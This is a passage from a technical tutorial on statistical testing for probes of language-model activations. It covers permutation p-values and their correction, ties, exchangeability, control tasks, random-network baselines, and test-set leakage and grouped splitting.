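Much smaller errors can also cause false discoveries. Phipson and Smyth consider 50,000 tests in which every p-value is too small by 1/50,000, and conclude that at least one false discovery is highly likely. If the tests are independent and the Bonferroni-adjusted p-values are compared with a cut-off of 0.05, the probability is about 65%.

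Something similar could happen in the running example if the researcher tested each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation separately. With 1,000 shuffles per number, the uncorrected formula would return about four exact zeros at each layer by chance, and about 131 across all 32 layers. (A later section covers corrections for searching over layers.)

### An objection to the added ones

Some statisticians prefer not to count the real score among the shuffled ones. Pesarin and Salmaso (2010), in *The Permutation Testing Approach*, define the p-value over every possible rearrangement of the data and use random shuffles to estimate it. The natural estimate is b/m because, on average, it is right and the corrected formula is slightly too high.

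Pesarin and Salmaso also object in principle to including the real score among the shuffled scores. Brainder's blog post *Biased, as it should be* summarises the argument from their book. They argue that if the property is there, the real score comes from a different distribution than the shuffled scores, so it doesn't belong among them. If the null hypothesis is true, all arrangements are equally likely, so there is no reason to guarantee the real one a place. *A Response to Anderson's (2013) Conceptual Distinction between the Critical p value* (Pesarin and Bonnini, 2013) gives the mathematical basis for the first point. When two groups differ, values are exchangeable within each group but not between groups, so the rearrangements are no longer equally likely.

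This is true, but it doesn't undermine the correction, because a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, which makes the real score interchangeable with the others. How the real score behaves when the property exists affects how often the test detects the property, but not how often it gives a false positive.

Brainder also replies that, with b/m, running fewer shuffles makes a p-value of zero more likely. If the null hypothesis is true, a single shuffle gives p = 0 half the time, 20 shuffles give it one time in 21, and 1,000 shuffles give it one time in 1,001. A complete list of rearrangements also includes the real one, so even Pesarin and Salmaso's ideal p-value can't be zero.

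The uncorrected formula is still reasonable for studying how precisely shuffles estimate the ideal p-value, as Marozzi (2004) does in *Some Remarks About the Number of Permutations One Should Consider*. If the ideal p-value is 0.05, 95% of estimates from 1,000 shuffles fall between about 0.036 and 0.064. With 10,000 shuffles, the range narrows to 0.046 to 0.054. Marozzi recommends 5,000 shuffles for tests at the 0.05 level and 10,000 at the 0.01 level.

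The corrected formula is better for a significance test because it needs no extra computation and controls false positives with any number of shuffles. Phipson and Smyth point out that using too few shuffles with this formula only makes the test less likely to detect a real effect.

Their proof had a gap, which Hemerik and Goeman (2018) filled in *Exact testing with random permutations*. The proof treats the shuffled datasets as independent draws from the null distribution, but they are all rearrangements of the same data. Hemerik and Goeman proved that the corrected formula is still valid if the allowed shuffles form a group. This means that the set includes leaving the labels as they are, every shuffle can be undone by one in the set, and any two shuffles in a row equal a single shuffle in the set. Ordinary random shuffling meets these conditions.

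### Repeated shuffles and small samples

Researchers usually draw each shuffle without checking whether it has come up before, which is called sampling with replacement. Some shuffles may then repeat each other or reproduce the real labelling, which makes the exact p-value slightly smaller than (b + 1)/(m + 1). The formula is therefore conservative and still safe to use. It is exact if there are no ties and the researcher draws only distinct shuffles, excluding the real labelling. Phipson and Smyth had never seen anyone in genomics draw shuffles this way, because it is surprisingly hard to program.

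The difference only matters when there are few possible labellings. Ten examples, five in each class, have 252. If *M* is the number of labellings, the exact p-value for shuffles with replacement is

p = (1/M) × Σ P(at most b of m shuffles reach the real score, if each does so with probability k/M)

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, …, M. With 100 shuffles and b = 0, this gives 0.0080, compared with 0.0099 from the simpler formula. With b = 5, the values are 0.057 and 0.059, while the uncorrected formula gives 0.05 and would lead a researcher to claim significance. Phipson and Smyth, in *Exact permutation p-values*, document an R function that does this calculation. In the running example, 100 prompts split evenly have about 10^29 labellings, so repeats are practically impossible.

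The number of labellings also sets a lower limit on the p-value, as the 32 arrangements of five folds did in an earlier example. With ten examples split evenly between two classes, a one-sided test can't go below 1/252, or about 0.004. In a two-sided test that treats the classes symmetrically, swapping them doesn't change the result, so there are only 126 distinct results and the limit is about 0.008. A correct permutation test on ten examples therefore can't produce a p-value that prints as 0.0000.

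Unequal classes raise the smallest possible p-value. With one positive example and 99 negative ones, there are only 100 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.01. Probes for rare misbehaviour can run into this limit.

The smallest possible p-value falls quickly as balanced samples grow. Marozzi gives 184,756 labellings for two groups of ten, as in the running example's test set. The researcher could keep the trained probe fixed and shuffle only the 20 test labels. If the probe got every prompt right, only the real labelling would match its predictions perfectly, so the exact p-value would be 1/184,756, or 0.0000054. The *permutation_test* function in the Python library SciPy goes through every labelling once if the researcher requests at least as many shuffles as there are labellings.

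### Tied scores

The derivation assumed that no two scores are equal, but a score out of 20 can take only 21 values, so ties are common. A shuffled score that equals the real one is "at least as extreme", so it has to count towards *b*.

Leaving out ties when comparing shuffled scores with the real score can change the conclusion. Suppose the real probe gets 14 of 20 prompts right, and the shuffled scores behave like coin tosses. About 5.8% of the shuffled scores will be 14 or higher, but only 2.1% will be higher than 14. A program that uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" would report a p-value well below 0.05 when it should be above 0.05.

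Counting ties in full makes the true false-positive rate somewhat lower than the chosen cut-off. Hemerik and Goeman describe a version that makes the two match exactly by drawing one random fraction between 0 and 1 and counting each tie, including the real score's tie with itself, as that fraction. But two people with the same data and the same shuffles can then get different p-values, so counting ties in full is probably better for most papers.

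Rounding errors can also hide ties. SciPy's documentation gives an example where the exact correlation is 0.8 but is stored as 0.7999999999999999. Some rearrangements with the same correlation come out as 0.7999999999999998, so a simple comparison treats them as lower, and the p-value is 0.146 instead of the correct 0.167. SciPy avoids this by treating nearly equal values as ties. The same error can occur when a probe's accuracy is averaged over five folds. Using the total number of correct answers avoids it, because that total is a whole number.

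### When the assumptions fail

A p-value can also be tiny because the test's assumptions are false. Suppose the 20 test prompts in the running example are five templates, each in four slightly different wordings, and the probe always gets all four versions of a template right or all four wrong. A guessing probe then has to guess right only five times to get a perfect score, so the chance is 1 in 32 and the correct p-value is 0.03. The coin-toss calculation, which treats the 20 prompts as independent, gives 0.00000095, about 33,000 times too small.

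A permutation test also needs labels that are exchangeable between examples, and more shuffles can't fix labels that aren't. According to Pesarin and Bonnini, labels are usually exchangeable when researchers assign subjects to treatments at random, or when the observations come from independent units. Probing researchers rarely assign a property to prompts at random, so they have to rely on the prompts being independent. If the prompts aren't independent, shuffling individual labels 100,000 times may only produce a smaller p-value that is still wrong.

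The choice of shuffles can also invalidate the test. Hemerik and Goeman warn that using only "balanced" shuffles, where each new class contains equal numbers of examples from the two original classes, produces too many false positives. These shuffles don't form a group, since they exclude the real labelling. If the test compares class averages, for example, any chance difference between the original classes cancels out in every balanced shuffle. The shuffled differences are then too small, so the real one looks more unusual than it is.

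P-values from formulas have a different weakness because they assume a particular shape for the distribution, even in its extreme tails. An example from netneurotools, a Python package for neuroscience, tests whether the average of each of two sets of 100 numbers differs from zero. A t-test gives p-values of 1.7 × 10^−22 and 2.4 × 10^−12, while a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles gives 0.000999 for both. The t-test can go so much lower because of its assumption about the distribution. A hundred observations can't confirm that shape at probabilities like 10^−22, so the exact exponent is not very reliable.

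### How to read a printed zero

In a permutation test, the number of shuffles often shows why a p-value was printed as 0.0000. With m shuffles, the smallest corrected p-value is 1/(m + 1), which prints as 0.0000 only if it is below 0.00005, so m must be at least 20,000. If a paper reports 1,000 shuffles and p = 0.0000, it almost certainly used the uncorrected formula, and the value should be 0.001.

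Whether a small p-value prints as zero depends on the number of decimals shown. A corrected value can print as 0.000 with 2,000 shuffles and as 0.00 with only 200. Zhao's 0.00498, from 200 shuffles, would have printed as 0.00.

Some studies run enough shuffles for a correctly calculated p-value to round to 0.0000. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) tested whether hidden factors could explain language models' apparent preferences. For each domain, it shuffled the list of options 25,000 times to simulate preferences unrelated to the feature of interest. It compared the real results with the simulated range instead of giving p-values, but a corrected p-value from that many shuffles could be as low as 0.00004, which prints as 0.0000.

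An exact zero from a permutation test suggests that the researcher wrote the code by hand or used a package other than scikit-learn or SciPy. The scikit-learn function *permutation_test_score*, a standard tool for testing classifiers, uses the corrected formula and counts ties. It runs 100 shuffles by default, so its smallest p-value is 1/101. The example in its documentation prints this minimum as 0.010, even though the real score of 0.810 is more than five standard deviations above the average shuffled score of 0.505. SciPy's function also adds the ones when it shuffles at random. With its default of 9,999 shuffles, the smallest p-value is 0.0001 for a one-sided test and 0.0002 for the default two-sided test, which doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values.

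An unrounded p-value can even show which formula the software used. An example in the documentation of mlxtend's *permutation_test*, another Python tool, uses 10,000 shuffles and prints 0.0066993. This equals 67/10,001, so 66 shuffled results were at least as extreme as the real one, and the software added one to both that count and the number of shuffles. The uncorrected formula would have given 0.0066.

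### How to write a small p-value

Authors can avoid this guesswork by reporting the p-value in scientific notation, along with the test and the counts used to calculate it. For a permutation test, those counts are *m* and *b*. Readers can then apply whichever formula they prefer and check whether the p-value is the smallest the test could return.

| Result | Printed value | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|
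| 20 of 20 independent prompts correct | 0.0000 | p = 9.5 × 10^−7 (one-sided exact binomial test against 50%, 20 of 20 correct) |
| 60 of 60 independent prompts correct, p-value found by subtraction | 0.0 | p = 8.7 × 10^−19 (same test, survival function, 60 of 60 correct) |
| No shuffled probe matches the real score | 0.0000 | p = 0.001, the smallest attainable value (permutation test, m = 1,000, b = 0) |
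| 20 of 20 prompts correct, but from five templates whose versions succeed or fail together | 0.0000 | p = 0.03 (one-sided exact binomial test on templates, 5 of 5 correct) |

An inequality such as p < 0.001 is also acceptable if it is true and the paper gives the same details. If no shuffle reaches the real score (b = 0), p is 0.000999 with 1,000 shuffles, so the inequality is barely true, but with 999 shuffles p is exactly 0.001 and the inequality is false. Writing p < 0.0001 after 1,000 shuffles is wrong, because the smallest possible p-value is about ten times larger than that. That claim requires at least 10,000 shuffles, with none reaching the real score.

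## Which null hypothesis a small p-value rejects

A small p-value is evidence against only the null hypothesis used to calculate it, and a probing experiment has several possible null hypotheses. In the running example, the probe labelled 18 of 20 test prompts correctly, which gave p = 0.0002 under the null hypothesis that each answer was a coin toss. Other null hypotheses give p-values from 0.0005 to 0.25 or more for the same result. In the table, "supposed" marks results invented for the comparison.

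| Null hypothesis | Test | p-value for 18 of 20 | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This probe's answers are unrelated to the test labels | Keep the probe, shuffle the 20 test labels | 0.0005 | This probe works on prompts like these |
| The labels are unrelated to the activations | Shuffle all 100 labels and retrain, 1,000 times | 0.001 | The activations carry information about the labels |
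| The two labels in each matched pair could be the other way round | Keep the probe, swap test labels only within pairs | 0.004 or 0.011 | The probe can distinguish prompts on the same topic |
| Arbitrary labels for topics are as easy to learn | Give each topic a random label and retrain, 999 times | 0.15 (supposed) | The probe does more than recognise topics |
| Networks with random weights do as well | Repeat the experiment on 99 random networks | 0.12 (supposed) | Training made the property easier to read |
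| A classifier that uses only word counts does as well | McNemar's test on the same 20 prompts | At least 0.25 (supposed: 15 correct) | The activations offer more than word counts |

### What to shuffle and what to retrain

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, distinguish two permutation tests. The first is the usual label shuffle, whose null hypothesis is that labels and activations are unrelated. Rejecting it supports only the claim that the activations carry some information about the labels. That information could be about the property itself or about anything correlated with it in these prompts, such as their length or a particular word.

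The second test keeps the labels and shuffles each number in the activations separately within each class, so a prompt may get its first number from one prompt and its second from another. Each number keeps its distribution within the class but loses its connection to the other numbers. If the real score is higher than the scores on shuffled data, the classifier was using combinations of numbers. For example, if the first number is a signal plus noise and the second is the same noise, a classifier can remove the noise by subtracting the second from the first, but this no longer works after the shuffle.

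The second test is probably less useful for probes. The 4,096 numbers in an activation are coordinates along a set of axes. Rotating the axes doesn't change how well a logistic regression with an L2 penalty can score, but it can change the result of the second test, so that test's p-value partly reflects the choice of axes.

A version of the first test that needs less compute keeps the trained probe and shuffles only the 20 test labels. Suppose the probe made one mistake in each class. Of the 184,756 possible arrangements, 101 match the probe's answers at least as well as the real labels do (100 with 18 matches and one with 20). The p-value is therefore 101/184,756, or about 0.0005.

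This version tests one particular probe, so it suits someone who plans to use that probe as a monitor. Retraining tests the whole method, including random variation in training. With a single held-out split, both tests are valid if the labels are exchangeable.

With cross-validation, the researcher has to retrain the probes for every shuffled dataset, because each prompt helps train the probes that classify the other prompts. Neuroscientists have studied this problem because they often train classifiers on small sets of brain scans, a method known as multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA). *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) compared several strategies in simulations and found that the only valid one was to repeat the entire cross-validation for each shuffle.

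The researcher can shuffle the labels once before cross-validation or separately for each fold. *MVPA permutation schemes* (2013) reports that the two schemes often give different p-values. Shuffling once keeps more of the data's structure and is the scheme that fits the 2021 simulations.

Ready-made software may use a different procedure. For example, *MVPANI*, a toolkit for analysing brain scans, shuffles only the training labels and scores the retrained classifier against the real test labels. It also uses the uncorrected formula, so its p-value can be exactly zero.

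### Pairs, templates and exchangeability

Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health list "permutation tests are assumption free" as a common misunderstanding, because the tests assume that the labels are exchangeable.

Many probing datasets consist of matched pairs, such as an honest and a deceptive version of the same request. Suppose the running example has 50 such pairs, ten of them in the test set. If the property has no effect on the activations, the two labels in a pair are interchangeable. But an ordinary shuffle often gives both prompts in a pair the same label, which could never happen in the real dataset. The correct method is to toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels. This allows 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements of the test labels instead of 184,756.

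The p-value for 18 of 20 now depends on where the probe made its two mistakes:

- **Both in the same pair.** The probe got nine pairs right and reversed one. Eleven of the 1,024 arrangements match its answers at least this well (one matches all ten pairs, and ten match nine), so p = 0.011. That is about 20 times the 0.0005 from the ordinary shuffle.
- **In different pairs.** In each of these two pairs, the probe gave both prompts the same label, so it is right about exactly one of them whichever way the labels fall. Only the other eight pairs count, and the probability that all eight match is 1/2^8, so p = 0.004.

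An ordinary shuffle can also make the p-value too large. Suppose the probe mostly responds to topic and gives both prompts the same label in six pairs (positive in three, negative in three). If it labels both prompts correctly in the other four pairs, it gets 14 of 20 prompts right. Swapping labels within pairs gives p = 1/16, or about 0.06, while the ordinary shuffle gives 0.09.

*Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a brain-imaging paper, calls this within-block exchangeability. It also describes whole-block exchangeability, which applies when all prompts in a group share a label, as different wordings of one template usually do. Labels must then be shuffled between whole groups. If the running example had 20 templates with five wordings each, a test set of 20 prompts could contain just four complete templates. If two were positive and two negative, their labels could be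 arranged in only six ways, so even a probe that got all 20 prompts right would have p = 1/6 when only the test labels are shuffled. For data with repeated measurements, *Multi-level block permutation* combines both kinds of shuffle and finds that this can detect more than either kind alone.

Researchers can also restrict a shuffle to rule out a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position.

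All 50 probes in its main analysis had a higher AUROC than their shuffled versions, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The shuffled probes reused the penalties chosen for the real ones, which gives the real probes a slight advantage, but probably one too small to explain these differences.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to show when a probe does well by recognising words it saw in training. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random.

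A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

With nearly 40,000 training sentences, both probes would easily have scored higher than they would with shuffled labels, and their p-values would have been equally small. But the neural network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence than the other probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech.

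A researcher can get a p-value, as well as a selectivity score, by drawing many control tasks. Suppose the prompts in the running example cover 20 topics. The five prompts on each topic share a label, and the split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. The researcher gives every topic a random label and retrains the probe, and does this 999 times. If 149 of these probes get at least 18 of the 20 test prompts right, the p-value is (149 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.15.

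The ordinary shuffle would still give a p-value of about 0.001, because it scatters the labels within each topic, so recognising a topic no longer helps the probe predict the label. The control task here is essentially a whole-block shuffle with topics as the blocks. If no topic or wording occurred in both training and test, control probes would score at about chance, and the control task would add little.

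*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same tag every time. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for a control task, but not for the real task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control task measures only what the probe can learn by itself. It obtained labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. This method got 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A possible explanation is that activations that identify each word already contain enough information to look up an arbitrary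 tag. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to interpret a score cautiously, but it doesn't prove that the property is absent.

Some papers use the term "control task" for ordinary shuffling of the labels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), for example, probed a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The probes predicted how much of a task remained, and those trained on real labels did much better than those trained on shuffled labels, even when the probes were large neural networks.

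When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the output of a linear probe that predicted progress with an R² of 0.95 hardly changed. The probe was probably relying on the images alone. A p-value from shuffled labels could not have revealed this, because the images do predict progress in the original data.

### Networks with random weights

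In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced the trained weights of the language model BERT with random ones and averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. A simple probe still predicted from these averages whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance in cross-validation.

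A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives different words different vectors. The average of the vectors in a sentence therefore depends on its words, and a probe can learn that the vectors for "awful" and "wonderful" go with different labels.

Méloux and colleagues propose a test with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The researcher gives the network new random weights many times, trains a probe on each version, and counts how many score at least as high as the probe on the trained network. The corrected formula then gives the p-value, with *m* as the number of random networks. They tried this with 20 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation on three tasks:

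| Task | Model and data | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, 1,000 sentences | No layer significantly better, although all were far above guessing |
| Parts of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, with its trained word vectors kept | The final layers significantly better |

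With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer of the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass a cut-off of 0.05, because a single random network that does as well raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. So the sentiment result is only weak evidence that training added nothing, and the trained network's advantage actually grew in the later layers.

For geography, Méloux and colleagues report that the final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. A formula based on the normal distribution would give a p-value near zero, but a p-value calculated by counting the random networks that score at least as high can't fall below 0.048 with so few networks.

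Random networks need no training, so a researcher with one GPU can usually test more than 20. In the running example, using 99 would lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.01. If 11 of the 99 scored at least 18 of 20, p would be 12/100, or 0.12.

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that, in many settings, standard quality scores were similar for trained and random networks, and it recommends random baselines as a routine check.

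The probe on random BERT arguably involves no statistical error. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about its input. Random BERT preserves much of its input, which includes words that reveal the sentiment. The labels and activations are therefore related, and a small p-value correctly rejects the hypothesis that they aren't. The dead salmon case is different because the salmon had no emotional responses to detect.

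This reply is right about the statistics, and the salmon comparison is a little unfair to probes. But the p-value is evidence for a weaker claim than the one most readers have in mind. To conclude that a model learned to represent sentiment, we need evidence that the trained network does better than a random one.

Similar accuracy on a trained and a random network is also inconclusive. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe got 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version. Selectivity was 31.4 points for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when it used the trained layer. They also cite earlier work in which trained networks clearly outperformed random ones when the probe had less training data. Small experiments may therefore distinguish trained from random networks better than their size suggests.

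### The prompt text, a smaller model or another probe

A trained network may beat random ones only because its activations reflect word meanings in general. Jalal-Kamali tested a more demanding alternative. The prompts that led Llama-3.3-70B to put off the task were also more ambiguous, and any competent model's activations would probably reflect that ambiguity.

Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that received the same prompts but hadn't written the responses. This probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.866 for the best layer of the 70B model. A probe on a model that played no part in the behaviour therefore achieved about 60% of the larger model's advantage over guessing.

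Jalal-Kamali argues that ambiguity alone doesn't explain the remaining 14 points, but concedes that the larger model may capture more detail from the same prompt. The permutation test's p-value of 0.005 can't help decide this, because the test only compares the result with those from shuffled labels.

McNemar's exact test suits this comparison because both probes classify the same prompts. It uses only the prompts that exactly one probe gets right. Suppose the two scores correspond to 87 and 72 correct answers out of 100. If the better probe got everything right that the other did, plus 15 more, the p-value is 0.00006. If the two probes had no mistakes in common, the better probe alone was right on 28 prompts and the other alone on 13, and the p-value is 0.03.

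Readers can't tell from the two scores which p-value is correct, so authors should publish the answers for each prompt, or at least the two counts. The calculation also treats all 100 answers as independent, which is only roughly true in cross-validation. The same test works for probes at two different layers.

A classifier based on word counts is a baseline that needs even less compute. Suppose one gets 15 of the 20 test prompts right in the running example, compared with 18 for the probe. The p-value is lowest if the probe also gets those 15 right, so that the two differ on only three prompts, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)^3 = 0.25. For p to fall below 0.05, the probe would have to get at least six prompts right that the baseline gets wrong, with none the other way round, so the baseline could get at most 12 right. A test set of 20 prompts can therefore give strong evidence that a probe beats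 guessing without showing that it beats a mediocre baseline.

To claim that the network uses the information, a researcher has to reject the null hypothesis that changing the activations makes no difference to behaviour. Jalal-Kamali took the 70B model's activations and removed the direction that separated the two classes. In one half of the prompts, the model switched from putting off the task to answering it on 14 prompts and switched the other way on 2 (p = 0.004). In the other half, it switched to answering on 18 prompts and the other way on none (p = 7.6 × 10^−6). Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

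Bhardwaj and colleagues got the opposite result for their robot. Their probe predicted progress almost perfectly, but shifting the robot's activations along the probe's direction, toward more progress, didn't produce the actions from a later stage of the task.

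## What a held-out test set guarantees, and how much a small one can show

All the p-values for 18 of 20 correct answers assume that the 20 test prompts had no influence on the probe and are a fair sample of the prompts the researcher cares about. If both assumptions hold, the test score gives an exact mathematical guarantee about the probe's accuracy, however badly the probe overfits its training data. With 20 prompts, though, the guarantee allows a wide range of accuracies.

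### The guarantee

Suppose the researcher has finished training a probe. Its true accuracy, *a*, is the share of prompts in some target population that it would label correctly. If the researcher now draws *n* test prompts independently from that population, the number of correct answers, *X*, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = (n choose k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k)

On average, the test accuracy X/n equals *a*, and its standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)/n). For a probe with a true accuracy of 90%, tested on 20 prompts, the standard deviation is 6.7 percentage points.

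The formula doesn't contain the number of weights or training prompts, so a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to 80 prompts gets the same guarantee as a rule someone wrote by hand.

The guarantee fails if the test prompts influenced the probe, if they are related to each other, or if the researcher's conclusion is about a different population. The last problem is easy to overlook. If one person wrote all 100 prompts in the running example in an afternoon, the result applies to prompts that person would write under similar conditions, and may not apply to what users type.

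The running example also departs slightly from the formula because its test set has exactly ten prompts per class instead of a random mix. The total number correct is still binomial if the probe is equally accurate on both classes. Otherwise it varies slightly less than the formula predicts, which is harmless because it only makes the usual intervals a little too wide.

### Test prompts with relatives in the training set

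Leakage often starts with how researchers write prompts. Suppose the 100 prompts come from 20 templates with five wordings each, and all five wordings have the same label. If the researcher picks 20 test prompts at random, at least one of the other four wordings of a given test prompt will almost certainly be in the training set (the chance that none is there is about 1 in 1,000). A probe that recognises templates could then score close to 100% without detecting the property. Near-duplicates, such as two prompts that differ only in a name, cause the same problem.

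Leakage can also push a score below chance. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple true and false statements to study whether language models represent truth. One dataset, "cities", has 1,496 statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Another, "neg_cities", contains their negations, so each true statement in one dataset has a false partner in the other.

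In a later experiment, a researcher trained probes on a random 80% of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%. The experiment included a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, which should contain no information about geography. Some of the probes scored well below 50%. With about 600 test statements, a probe performing at chance should rarely score below 46%.

This is probably because a random split of a balanced dataset gives the two parts opposite imbalances. Suppose ten statements mention India. Because of the negations, five are true and five are false. If the split puts five true and three false ones in the training set, the probe learns that statements about India tend to be true. The two that remain for testing are both false. A probe that relies only on the words in a statement will therefore be wrong more often than right.

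The negated partners probably make this worse. About 80% of the test statements have their negation in the training set, with almost the same words and the opposite label.

This explanation came from a discussion of the result, not a controlled test. Probes on a larger dataset of 10,000 generated texts didn't score far below 50%, but that dataset also had no negated partners, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

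The effect is easiest to see when a researcher leaves out one example at a time. If 50 of 100 prompts are positive and the researcher leaves out a positive one, the training set has 49 positive and 50 negative prompts. A classifier that has learned only which class is more common will predict "negative" and be wrong. The reverse happens when a negative prompt is left out, so the classifier's accuracy over all 100 prompts is 0%. In *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) studied below-chance scores in data with few samples and weak effects.

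Leakage raises the score when related prompts share a label and lowers it when they have opposite labels. If a probe scores 35%, the split is the first thing to check.

### Preprocessing and repeated looks

Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Some also use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most. If they calculate the averages, standard deviations or directions from all 100 prompts, the test prompts influence the probe before it is tested.

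Neither step uses the labels, so the damage is usually small. Using all the labels to decide which numbers to keep is far worse. Among 4,096 independent numbers of pure noise, the one that best matches 100 random labels will typically have a correlation of about 0.37 with them. That correlation extends to the test prompts, because their labels were used to select the number. A probe trained on a few dozen such numbers could do well on the test set even if the labels were random.

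The remedy is to fit every preprocessing step on the 80 training prompts and apply it unchanged to the 20 test prompts. A scikit-learn pipeline does this automatically.

Marks and Tegmark, by contrast, subtracted each dataset's own average from its activations, even when they tested a probe on a new dataset, because they wanted to know whether the direction of truth was the same across datasets. This is a reasonable way to compare directions, but a monitor that sees one prompt at a time has no dataset average to subtract, so its accuracy could be lower.

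Test data can also leak through the researcher. Suppose the probe gets 14 of 20 test prompts right, for a p-value of 0.058. The researcher looks at the six mistakes, decides that three of those prompts were ambiguous, and removes them. The score is now 14 of 17, and the p-value is 0.006. The three prompts may really be ambiguous, but the researcher didn't check the 14 correct ones for ambiguity, so the new p-value is invalid.

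Running the test again after each change to the experiment has a similar effect. If ten versions of a probe all guess and their scores are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one gets 15 or more of the 20 prompts right. (A later section covers choosing the best layer this way.)

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, showed how large the effect can be, using brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He inverted the labels in every second scanning session, so the true accuracy of any classifier should be 50%. Then he tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score rose to 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. Someone with four sessions who reported only the best combination would have overstated the accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

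The reusable holdout technique adds noise to some test scores so that a researcher can consult them repeatedly with less risk of overfitting. Varoquaux calls it a beautiful improvement but points out that it can't remove the uncertainty of a small sample.

### Splitting by group

The researcher keeps related prompts together by giving each prompt a group label and assigning whole groups to training or testing. Two prompts belong in the same group if they share a template or source text, form a matched pair, or are near-duplicates. If prompt A shares a template with B, and B is the negation of C, all three belong in the same group. In scikit-learn, *GroupShuffleSplit* keeps groups whole in a single split, and *GroupKFold* does so in cross-validation.

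Researchers can easily choose groups that are too small. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. Qiu first assigned whole templates to one of two parts, separately for each difficulty level. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and in each of 20 splits, between 28 and 37 questions ended up in both parts, which was most or all of the questions in the smaller part. Qiu had to redo the split by original question to find out that the leak had hardly changed the main result.

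Grouped splitting makes the test fairer, but it doesn't make the test prompts independent of each other. If a test set of 20 prompts consists of four complete templates, none of those templates appeared in the probe's training data, but the 20 prompts still cover only four templates.

### Testing on a new dataset

A grouped split still draws training and test prompts from the same collection, so both share its quirks of topic, style and length. Testing the probe on a separately built dataset removes many of these shared quirks, but it also changes the target population to a different kind of prompt.

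Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 92% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation. A probe that had memorised which numbers go with which labels couldn't have done that. But probes trained on "cities" alone generalised poorly to "neg_cities", which a test on a held-out fifth of "cities" would not have revealed. Training on statements together with their negations improved generalisation.

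*How well do truth probes generalise?* extended this to about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat and 18 datasets. Each dataset had separate parts for training, choosing the best probe, and testing. It measured "recovered accuracy", a probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes on middle and later layers, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best probe averaged 92.8%.

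A reader of the report pointed out that recovered accuracy can make a weak probe look good. If the best probe on a two-class dataset is only 60% accurate, tossing a coin recovers 83% of that accuracy. The author replied that the reference accuracies looked sensible, and for at least one dataset the reference was 99.3%, so coin tosses would recover only about half of it. Plain accuracy on each dataset would still be easier to interpret.

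A poor score on a new dataset doesn't show that the original score was wrong, because the probe may detect the property in one kind of text and not in another. But if a paper's only evidence is a held-out fifth of one dataset, a claim that the model represents deception in general goes well beyond what the test can support.

### How accurate is a probe that gets 18 of 20 right?

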